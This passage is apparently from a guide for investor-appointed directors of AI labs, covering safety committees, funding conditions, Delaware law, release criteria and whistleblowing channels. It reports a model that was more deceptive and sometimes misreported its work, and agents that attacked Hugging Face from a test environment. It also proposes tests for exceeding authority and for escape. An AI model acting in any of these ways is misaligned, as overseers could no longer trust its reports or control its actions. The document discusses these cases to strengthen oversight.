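The board should also consider where to write these rules down. If it creates a committee by an ordinary resolution, a majority of directors can usually abolish it the same way, perhaps during a difficult launch. Rules in the company's charter are much safer, because the directors can't change them without a stockholder vote. At Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, adding such rules would require the founders to agree to limit themselves. OpenAI's committee has better protection than any of these, because the company promised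 two attorneys general to keep the committee.

### The hours it takes

This charter gives committee members a lot of work. The estimate below assumes that the lab develops four major models a year and that each needs a decision before training, before internal use and before release.

| Work | Assumption | Hours per member each year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly meetings | 12 meetings, with three hours of preparation and three of discussion | 72 |
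| Decisions on models | 12 decisions, with ten hours each to read the paper, check some of its sources and question its author | 120 |
| Incidents | Four, at ten hours each | 40 |
| Internal auditors and outside assessors | Four sessions, at six hours each with reading | 24 |
| Time at the lab with staff | Six days of eight hours | 48 |
| Total | | 304 |

Directors of US listed companies spend an average of roughly 250 hours a year on all board work, according to surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors. The safety committee alone would take more than that. Good staff could perhaps halve the time each decision needs, which would bring the total down to 244 hours, still about as much as an ordinary board seat. The chair would need considerably more.

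Not For Private Gain makes the same point about OpenAI, calling it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees. Someone who already runs a large company, as Narasimhan does, would struggle to find 300 hours for a committee. The board should ask candidates for the committee to list their other commitments and say which they would give up. An outsider can count each member's other posts and ask how many full-time staff the committee employs.

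## What conditions can a director attach to funding, training and release?

A safety committee that can refuse a release should set its criteria for approval in advance. Otherwise each decision may depend on how badly managers want that release. The investor can require some conditions in its funding contract. The rest need a board vote, so the investor's director has to persuade the other directors.

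| Condition | How to get it | Where lawyers write it | After the company lists its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tranche, an instalment paid only when the company meets agreed conditions | Contract | Stock purchase agreement | No leverage left once the investor has paid |
| Protective provision | Contract | Charter | Ends when the investors' shares convert |
| Consent of the investor's director | Contract | Charter | Ends with the right to name her |
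| Information covenant, a promise to share records | Contract | Investors' rights agreement | Usually ends |
| Release condition | Board vote | Board resolution or charter | Continues until the board changes it |
| Safety budget | Board vote | Annual budget | Continues if the board renews it |
| Pay tied to safety | Board vote | Executives' bonus plan | Continues, and the company has to publish the main terms |

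### What an investor can write into the deal

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body, publishes model contracts that most American venture deals start from. They deal with preferred stock, the class of shares with extra rights that venture investors usually buy. An investor could adapt several clauses in the 2020 edition of NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* to cover the safety of a company's products, which the term sheet does not address.

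The NVCA added tranches to its model purchase agreement in October 2025. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* gives the example of an investor who pays $5 million up front and another $5 million if the company reaches a sales target or wins approval for a drug. Drug companies have raised money this way for years, and their investors make payments depend on a regulator's judgment that a product is safe and works. A safety-minded investor would want something similar from an AI lab.

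The hardest part is deciding who judges whether the company has met the condition. Investors like to keep that decision for themselves, and founders fear that an investor will use it to back out. According to *Milestone Money* (Kapen, 2025), the NVCA suggests having the board or a third party certify it instead. For an AI lab, the clause might make the second payment due once an outside assessor has tried to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) under an agreed plan, given the board its full report, and certified that it has done both.

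Withholding a safety tranche can also backfire, because a lab that is short of money may release a model sooner to earn revenue, or cut the staff working on safety. The contract could avoid this by letting the investor pay part of the money into an account restricted to the missing safety work. Kapen describes partial funding and a 60-day grace period as common ways to soften a missed milestone. If a lab gets a grace period for safety work, it should also delay the release.

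An investor that withholds money over a disputed safety test also takes a risk. The model agreement now has an optional clause that converts an investor's preferred shares into ordinary ones if the investor fails to pay a tranche it owes, so an investor that lost the dispute could lose its other rights as well.

Protective provisions usually cover financial decisions. Under the NVCA term sheet, the company needs investors' written consent to sell itself, to change its charter in ways that hurt them, or to borrow above a set limit. An investor could also add a requirement for consent before the company weakens its safety framework or lets the public download a model that has crossed a capability threshold. Consent must come from holders of an agreed percentage of the preferred shares, so a small investor would need other holders' support to block a decision.

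The term sheet also has an optional list of decisions that need the approval of at least one director elected by the preferred shareholders. The list includes hiring or dismissing executives, changing their pay, entering new lines of business and licensing important technology. Adding "releasing a frontier model" would give the investor's director a veto. Because her fund has so much money at stake, the clause would be better if it required the safety committee's approval instead.

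Information covenants are the least burdensome of these terms for a lab to grant. Under the NVCA's version, large investors that don't compete with the company receive its accounts and budget and may visit its premises and speak to its staff. A safety version would add outside assessors' full reports, notice of serious incidents within 24 hours, and 30 days' warning of any change to the safety framework. The company should send the sensitive material to the director and not to the fund.

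### What ends when the company lists

In the NVCA's model, preferred shares automatically become ordinary shares when the company completes a large enough stock listing. This also ends the protective provisions and the right to elect a director, which last only while enough preferred shares exist. Information covenants usually end at the same time. A listed company generally can't give one shareholder important unpublished information unless that shareholder agrees to keep it confidential.

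Anthropic's share classes after its listing do not appear to give investors a veto. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes and mentions no special rights for financial investors in any of them. An investor who wants a new safety condition at Anthropic now has to obtain it through the board.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. If it does so in 2027, its next private funding round may be the last in which investors can easily ask for conditions. They could also ask for a separate contract that stays in force after the listing, but court cases have unsettled the legal status of such contracts over the past few years.

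### Can a contract bind the board?

Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, signed such a contract with his own company the day before its shares began trading in 2014. The contract required the board to get his written consent before taking any of 18 kinds of action, which covered almost everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares in the company sued.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of a company's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that the consent rights broke this rule because together they let the directors manage the company only as far as Moelis allowed. He also struck down a term that gave Moelis's nominees a proportionate share of the seats on every committee.

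The company had argued that every contract limits a board. A lender, for example, may treat a dividend as a default. Laster answered that courts can tell an ordinary commercial deal from an arrangement about who governs the company. He added that Moelis could have obtained most of the same powers lawfully by putting them in the charter.

Many investors had similar contracts. Hiatt (2025) says they are popular because they can preserve an investor's control after its share of the votes has shrunk. Within months, Delaware's legislature passed section 122(18), which took effect in August 2024. This section of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a company promise current or prospective shareholders that it will not take a listed action, or that it will first get the consent of named people or bodies.

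In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling, but only because the pension fund had waited nearly ten years to sue. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the consent rights were valid. An investor who signs such a contract today would therefore rely on the statute, which has limits of its own:

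- The contract cannot contradict the company's charter, or include anything that would be illegal in a charter.
- The company must receive something in return, and the board sets the minimum.
- Shareholders can still sue over what directors do under the contract. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* points out that a valid agreement does not protect an action that breaches fiduciary duty.

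Troutman Pepper Locke's *Modeling the Market* describes a 2015 Delaware ruling, *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, that a veto for one particular director is valid only if it is in the charter. Section 122(18) now mentions the consent of directors among the things a company can promise, which seems to relax the rule, but a careful lawyer would still put the veto in the charter.

An investor could avoid most of these problems by asking the company to promise only that it will release no frontier model without the safety committee's approval and will give the investor ten working days' notice of each release. The investor could then go to court if the company skipped the committee, but would not itself decide whether the model was safe. The notice is essential because a company can release a model in minutes, while a court needs at least a few days to stop it.

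### The conditions investors have set

Investors have already attached governance conditions to their funding of AI labs. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless the company converted to a more ordinary for-profit business, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Investors wanted shares without a cap on their profits, which the old nonprofit structure did not allow.

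SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a similar condition the next year. It agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion but said it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank completed the investment in December. The condition gave OpenAI's managers a deadline and a good reason to meet it, but OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so the condition doesn't fully explain the change.

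The safety terms in that restructuring came from the attorneys general. No investor is known to have asked for them. No publicly known financing of a frontier lab, including the OpenAI precedents and Anthropic's large funding rounds, has made payment depend on a safety test, a safeguard or a pause. Companies seldom publish their financing contracts, so some may contain such a condition.

The closest precedent is a 2017 grant in which the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, hoping to influence the lab's approach to safety. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, but the grant did not depend on any test of OpenAI's models.

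Even investors in a company founded for safety seem to have relied on its intentions. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, describes its work as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). No report of its funding rounds mentions a condition the company must meet to keep the money.

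### How much does one refusal cost a lab?

Suppose a lab expects $4 billion from one investor at a post-money valuation (the value of the whole company, including the new money) of $1 trillion. The investor refuses to pay because the lab has missed a safety condition. The lab finds a replacement within a week, but the new investor will pay only a share price based on a $950 billion valuation.

| | Original investor | Replacement |
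|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $1,000 billion | $950 billion |
| Stake sold | 0.40% | 0.42% |

The existing shareholders give up an extra 0.021% of the company, worth about $0.2 billion. If *A* is the amount raised and the valuation falls from *V*₀ to *V*₁, the cost at the lower valuation is

*A* × (1 − *V*₁/*V*₀) = $4 billion × 5% = $0.2 billion.

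A lab would profit from skipping the safety work if it expected to earn more than $0.2 billion by doing so. Losing one investor could cost it even less than that, since a popular lab may find a replacement at the full price. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to list, and thezvi notes that it had spent very little of that money. The market expected the listing to bring in about $100 billion more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

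The result would change if investors coordinated. Suppose the lab is raising $100 billion, and enough investors insist on the condition that the lab could sell shares only at a $700 billion valuation if it refused. Refusing would then raise the stake sold from 10% to 14.3%. The cost would be 30% of $100 billion, or $30 billion, 150 times as much as in the first case.

Investors can coordinate most easily within one funding round, where a lead investor often negotiates terms that the others share. A wider agreement to withhold money from a lab could raise problems under competition law, so investors should take legal advice first. Their unwillingness to act may be a bigger obstacle. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes venture investors at a San Francisco event in October welcoming the government's hands-off approach to AI as good for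 profits.

Conditions are also more effective where capital is scarce. Singh, citing *The Economist*, reports that 29 new AI research labs raised a combined $23 billion over two years and that fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. A lab without revenue can't easily refuse an investor's terms. An investor who wants a safety veto should ask for it while the company is small and have it written into the charter, so that later investors would have to negotiate to remove it.

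A public refusal to invest could matter even if the company doesn't need the money. If other investors valued the whole company 5% lower because of the refusal, existing shareholders would lose $50 billion on paper, compared with $0.2 billion from the extra shares. The other investors might equally conclude that one fund was too cautious. An investor can usually announce that it declined to invest, but the announcement is less persuasive because it can't reveal confidential test results to explain why.

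### What the director needs a board vote for

The budget gives a director an easier way to influence how a lab uses money it already has. A safety budget reserves staff and computing power for reducing risk, so that managers can't quietly move them to the next product. In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the next year that the team responsible had never received close to that amount, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

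A board resolution could prevent this by setting a minimum share of computing power for safety work each quarter and naming someone to measure it. It could read, "At least 15% of the computing power used for research and training each quarter will go to safety projects approved by the safety committee. The chief financial officer will report the actual figure within 20 days, and any shortfall will be added to the next quarter." The 15% is an example, and the board should choose its own number after hearing how much computing power the safety teams could use.

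Managers may object that every processor spent on safety makes the company fall behind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among research that makes models more capable, safety research and customers. In this model, the lab can shift computing power from customers to safety without delaying new capabilities. If the probability of a catastrophe at full speed were 75%, making this shift early on would reduce it to 51%; if it were 25%, the shift would reduce it to 14%.

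These percentages depend on assumptions about how far safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Gan's comparison between rules is more useful to a director. A rule that took computing power only from customers came within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also slowed capability research. He also found that a lab loses little by committing to a constant share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless the research also makes models more capable. The resolution should therefore exclude projects whose main effect is a better product.

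Tying pay to safety is harder to get right. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that a third of the individual part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. A lab could do the same for catastrophic risk. But after the drilling company Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the company told shareholders in 2011 that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety and paid bonuses on that basis. Its formula measured the rate and potential severity of accidents, so a year with one disaster could still score well.

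The board should reward managers for work they control, such as delivering risk papers on time, fixing the faults that assessors find and reporting incidents within a day. Rewarding them for low incident counts would discourage reporting. The board could also hold back part of each executive's bonus for three years and cancel that part if the executive withheld a test result from the board.

Such a plan would matter most for executives below the founders. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of a company worth roughly $2 trillion, or nearly $30 billion each on average, and no plausible bonus would change their behaviour. A bonus might well influence the manager who signs the risk paper, so hers should never depend on the launch date.

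### A model release condition

The board could adopt the condition below as a resolution. It fits the committee charter outlined earlier, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Activity | The company will not release a frontier model, or give a released model substantially more tools or users, without the safety committee's approval. |
| Evidence on abilities | For each capability threshold, the risk paper gives a verdict of crossed, ruled out or can't tell, using a score set before testing began. The company treats "can't tell" as crossed. |
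| Evidence on safeguards | For each threshold treated as crossed, outside testers have spent at least 200 hours trying to get past the safeguards and have not succeeded. |
| Evidence on behaviour | In 3,000 independent runs that resemble real use, the model never seriously exceeded its authority or gave a false account of its work. |
| Certifier | An outside assessor hired by the committee certifies that the tests covered the exact version for release and that the results are complete. The committee decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. |
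| Deadline | The committee receives the evidence and certificate ten working days before the planned release. The certificate expires after 60 days, or when staff make a change that could affect the results. |
| Default | Without a certificate and an approval, there is no release. If the committee does not answer in ten working days, the full board decides. |
| Amendment | The full board can change this condition by a two-thirds vote, with published reasons. A change does not apply to a model that staff have already begun testing. |

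By the calculation used earlier for 300 clean runs, 3,000 clean runs rule out only rates of serious misbehaviour above about 0.1%. The board may want to rule out even lower rates for models that can act without supervision.

The certifier and the committee have separate jobs because a certifier can establish whether 200 hours of testing took place, but directors have to judge how much risk the public should bear and defend that judgment.

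### Would the condition have worked in 2026?

OpenAI held back its models several times in 2026. In August it paused some work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. Mint called this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model over security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September it suspended training in which its most capable models use tools.

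The model condition would not have applied to any of these pauses, because it covers only releases. Agents also attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any release decision. The board therefore needs similar conditions for training and internal use. The evidence would include tests showing that the model can't escape its environment, and confirmation that monitoring covers every run in which the model has tools. The default would be to stop a run when monitoring fails.

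A training condition would have been most useful for deciding when to restart the run. Managers under pressure to resume work can easily persuade themselves that a problem is fixed. If the board had specified during the pause what evidence was needed to restart, an outsider could later have checked whether OpenAI had that evidence by August 28.

The release condition fits GPT-6.1 Astra better. OpenAI planned to release the model in October but cancelled the launch after testing. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

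That model would probably have failed the behaviour test in the table, so the condition would have led to the same decision. OpenAI's managers made that decision without any known condition from an investor, which is evidence that a lab can restrain itself at real commercial cost. But Jain's statement did not quantify the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI will hold its successor to the same standard when a competitor is about to launch.

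A company can weaken a promise that it makes to itself, as Anthropic did. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not good enough for a model's abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company's listing documents take a similar position. On thezvi's reading, they mean that Anthropic will admit embedded assessors by itself but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

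Anthropic was still a private company in February, and a protective provision could have required the Trust's consent before the company weakened the policy, but no investor seems to have negotiated one. The amendment rule in the model condition would not have stopped the change if two-thirds of the directors wanted it. But it would have kept the old promise in force for any model already in testing, so the board could not have dropped a safeguard for that model after seeing an unfavorable test result.

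Faridi (2026) reported in December, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*, that both companies have publicly called for structured constraints on frontier models. A director could ask managers which of those constraints they would accept now, in a resolution that binds their own company.

### Keeping the condition honest

Strict conditions could make a lab's risk assessments worse. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a hard commitment to pause puts staff under pressure to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that the safeguards are good enough, because pausing would be so costly. The company then formally keeps its promise but understands its risks less well.

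Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He was also well placed to see the pressure. His argument fits Schuett's concern that staff have strong reasons to approve their own safeguards. It doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic knowingly reported a false result. Even without a pause commitment, the pressure would remain, because a finding of danger would still be bad for business.

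The model condition reduces the temptation in several ways. Staff gain nothing from a vague result, because "can't tell" has the same consequences as "crossed". They can't move the threshold after seeing the score, and the assessor who certifies the results doesn't benefit from the launch. If a model crosses a threshold, the project can continue, but the company has to show that its safeguards work or release the model to fewer people. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks and still released it, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted to a small group. Engineers will report a dangerous ability more readily if they expect a month of extra work rather than a cancelled model.

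The investor should likewise pay any tranche once the assessor has completed the tests and delivered the full report to the board, whatever the report concludes. If the $4 billion depended on a good result, the lab would have another reason to find one.

The board can also check whether past verdicts were right. Six months after each release, the assessor would compare the abilities staff ruled out with what users and attackers managed to do. If the model turned out to have an ability that staff had ruled out in the risk paper, the committee would ask whether the testers could reasonably have found it, and would require more testing before accepting the same verdict on the next model.

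## How can staff warnings reach the board without being filtered or punished?

The model release condition requires 200 hours of outside attempts to get past a safeguard. A certifier can count the hours, but an engineer who worked with the testers might know that they spent most of that time on a filter her team had already fixed. Staff like her often learn of a danger weeks before the directors do, because they run the tests and hear colleagues' doubts. The board reads a paper that managers write after deciding what to recommend.

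An employee's warning can fail in three ways. She may never give it, because she expects nobody to listen or fears losing her job and shares. Managers may soften it as they pass it up. Or she may give it and be punished for it, and her colleagues will then keep their doubts to themselves.

Managers can soften a warning without meaning to mislead anyone, because each of them shortens it and removes whatever sounds alarmist. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Warnings can also be dropped before they reach the board. If they have to go through four people, and each person passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, the board hears only about 41% (0.8⁴).

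### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI's departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. That was 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit Koch founded to support people who raise concerns at AI companies.

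Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, and Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard agreements, and AIWI reports that Anthropic promised not to enforce old ones against people who raise safety concerns. A director can check for a repeat by reading the current exit agreement and asking how many people have signed anything different.

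In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with them. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks were not yet illegal. The signatories asked labs to stop using agreements that bar criticism over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

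The signatories also conceded that once such a channel for warnings existed, staff should use it before going public, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and held question-and-answer sessions with the board.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October, and California passed SB 53 the next year. Neither guarantees that staff can speak up safely. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. A board committee could at least read her personnel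 file and find out when managers first complained about her.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and his post had more than 150 million views within two days.

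Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why the post spread when many similar warnings had not. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon never explained what people were supposed to do. Some people also suspect that AI companies' talk of doom is a kind of advertising. But Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He may still have wanted attention, but that wouldn't make his warning false.

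The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. An Anthropic director should have been more interested in Hubinger's agreement than in the number of views. She could have asked both men what they had already raised inside the company, who heard it, and what answer they got. Coxon's complaint was about the company's whole direction rather than a broken rule, and most official channels handle such complaints badly.

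### What the law protects

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) prohibits AI developers from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, such an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

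A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate. If she sues over retaliation, she must show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

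Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. At least once a quarter, they must share "the disclosures and responses" with their officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses. A director can therefore ask for the reports themselves and refuse a slide that only counts them. Once she has read a serious warning, she can't easily claim she didn't know about it, and under *Stone v. Ritter* she could be liable for consciously ignoring it.

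California's SB 53 has large gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, or explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. It also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. California's labour regulator can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. An employee who uses the internal channel in good faith has a claim under SB 53 for retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

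A company could also argue that the law does not cover a message an employee sends directly to a director, because an outside director isn't an employee and no single director has authority over staff. A court might well reject that argument, but the board can make it harder to raise by formally authorising the safety committee's chair to receive and investigate staff reports.

The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025 for suspected breaches of the AI Act. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it, anonymously if they wish, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), so an investor's director apparently could too. EU protection against retaliation has covered reports about the AI Act only since August 2, 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). The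 EU's general whistleblower directive also requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. These EU rules probably do little to help a researcher in San Francisco on a California contract.

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

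The Sarbanes–Oxley Act already protects staff at listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, including to a supervisor. It also requires these companies' audit committees to take anonymous complaints about accounting. A board could extend that complaint system to safety instead of building a new one.

### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies compare

OpenAI (2026) published its current whistleblowing policy in January. Anthropic published one in December 2025, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls partial because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The table takes the missing details of Anthropic's process from version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was then in force.

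| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, other people or society | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | An anonymous hotline that allows replies | Anonymous notice to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who receives reports | The compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy |
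| Retaliation | Banned, including subtle forms such as isolating someone | Banned |
| Route to the board | Compliance may pass a concern to the safety committee; staff have no right of appeal | A director can receive reports about the officer's own conduct |

OpenAI's reporting channel covers much more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's published policy gives employees no way to report a launch they think is dangerous but within the rules. The channel probably also covers less since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because failing to pause is no longer a breach.

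Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's 2024 policy sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. A company's lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting. OpenAI has since put its compliance team in charge. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls this progress but says it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from the lawyers and executives. A director can find out by asking who sets the head of compliance's pay and who could dismiss her.

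AIWI also credits OpenAI with new deadlines of two working days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update. But OpenAI set these deadlines for reports of misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over. The review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, is meant to establish whether "the right decision makers" had enough information. An engineer who correctly warns that a model is unsafe could therefore be told that the proper people had considered it.

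The 2024 policy also barred staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version doesn't include that ban. Instead, OpenAI promises there that it can't access data revealing who sent a report. This may not help much at a lab, where perhaps six people know about a test result and a report's content could give its author away. A director should ask OpenAI to restore the ban.

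These two companies are still ahead of the others. In January 2026, AIWI found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies.

### Do internal channels work?

The best evidence comes from ordinary companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports from staff at listed US companies, using data from the hotline provider NAVEX Global. Companies whose staff use of these systems was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

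More reports can be a good sign because the number depends on both how many problems a company has and what share of them staff report. A company with 100 problems whose staff report one in ten gets 10 reports. A company with 50 problems whose staff report six in ten gets 30 reports, so its managers can fix more problems.

Stubben and Welch's results are correlations, and well-run companies may have both more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits. The reports also concerned ordinary corporate misconduct, such as harassment, theft and dubious accounting. An investigator can usually establish whether someone stole money, but experts may disagree for years about whether a model is too dangerous to train. The study gives a director good reason to worry when staff report few problems, but it doesn't show that a hotline would prevent a catastrophe.

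NAVEX's clients typically receive around 1.5 reports a year per 100 employees. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would get about 75 a year, and few would be about catastrophic risk. If the lab's quarterly reports to directors show no safety concerns for a year, the director should ask staff whether they know the reporting channel exists and whether they would use it.

Some staff would have good reason not to report concerns internally. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that internal reporters need protection too, though it doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than going outside, since most people presumably start by telling someone at work. Dodd–Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, protects only people who have also reported to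 the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### A channel the board could set up

The board should hire an outside recipient, such as a law firm or an ombudsman's office that does no other work for the company. Only the safety committee could dismiss it. Apollo's assessors inside OpenAI couldn't fill this role, because they can't take reports from staff in confidence. A report would then go through these steps:

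1. An employee or contractor sends the report to the outside recipient, by name or anonymously. She describes where the evidence is and doesn't copy it.
2. Within one working day, the recipient removes details that could identify her and sends the full text to the committee's chair and the head of safety at the same time. Anyone whom the report accuses does not receive it.
3. The chair replies within five working days and names the person who will investigate. If the concern is about a training run in progress or a release due within two weeks, the limit is 24 hours.
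4. Within 20 working days, the employee gets a written answer on the substance. The investigator explains what she found and what the company will change, or why she disagrees.
5. If the employee isn't satisfied, she can appeal once to the whole committee.
6. Every quarter, all directors receive the reports and answers, with a list of any that missed a deadline. The recipient limits access to details about weapons or security weaknesses.

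The investor's director shouldn't be the main recipient of staff warnings, because her fund has a stake in the outcome. If staff write to her anyway, she should tell them that she has to pass the concern to the committee's chair, that she will not volunteer their names, and that they may want their own lawyer. She should not forward the message to her fund.

The committee also needs to know what happens to people after they report. Retaliation can be a poor review a year later, which nobody would connect to the report. The outside recipient could track each reporter's pay, reviews, promotions and any departure for two years and compare them with those of colleagues at the same level. The recipient would ask for the records of everyone in the relevant teams, so that the request doesn't reveal reporters' names to the company.

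Suppose 12 people report concerns in a year, and five of them leave within the next 12 months. If 15% of comparable staff leave in a normal year, the committee would expect about two departures, and the chance of five or more would be about 2%. That would justify a closer look at all five cases, though it wouldn't prove retaliation, because people who worry about safety may be more likely to resign anyway.

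Some people who would never file a report would answer a direct question. Twice a quarter, the chair and one other director should meet six employees below executive level, without managers present. The recipient should pick them at random from the teams that train, test and secure the models, so that nobody can infer anything from an invitation. Useful questions include "What do people on your team worry about that the board hasn't heard?" and "When did someone last change a decision by objecting to it?" The chair should also offer an hour-long exit interview to everyone who leaves those teams, so that the board can hear from someone like Coxon before he posts.

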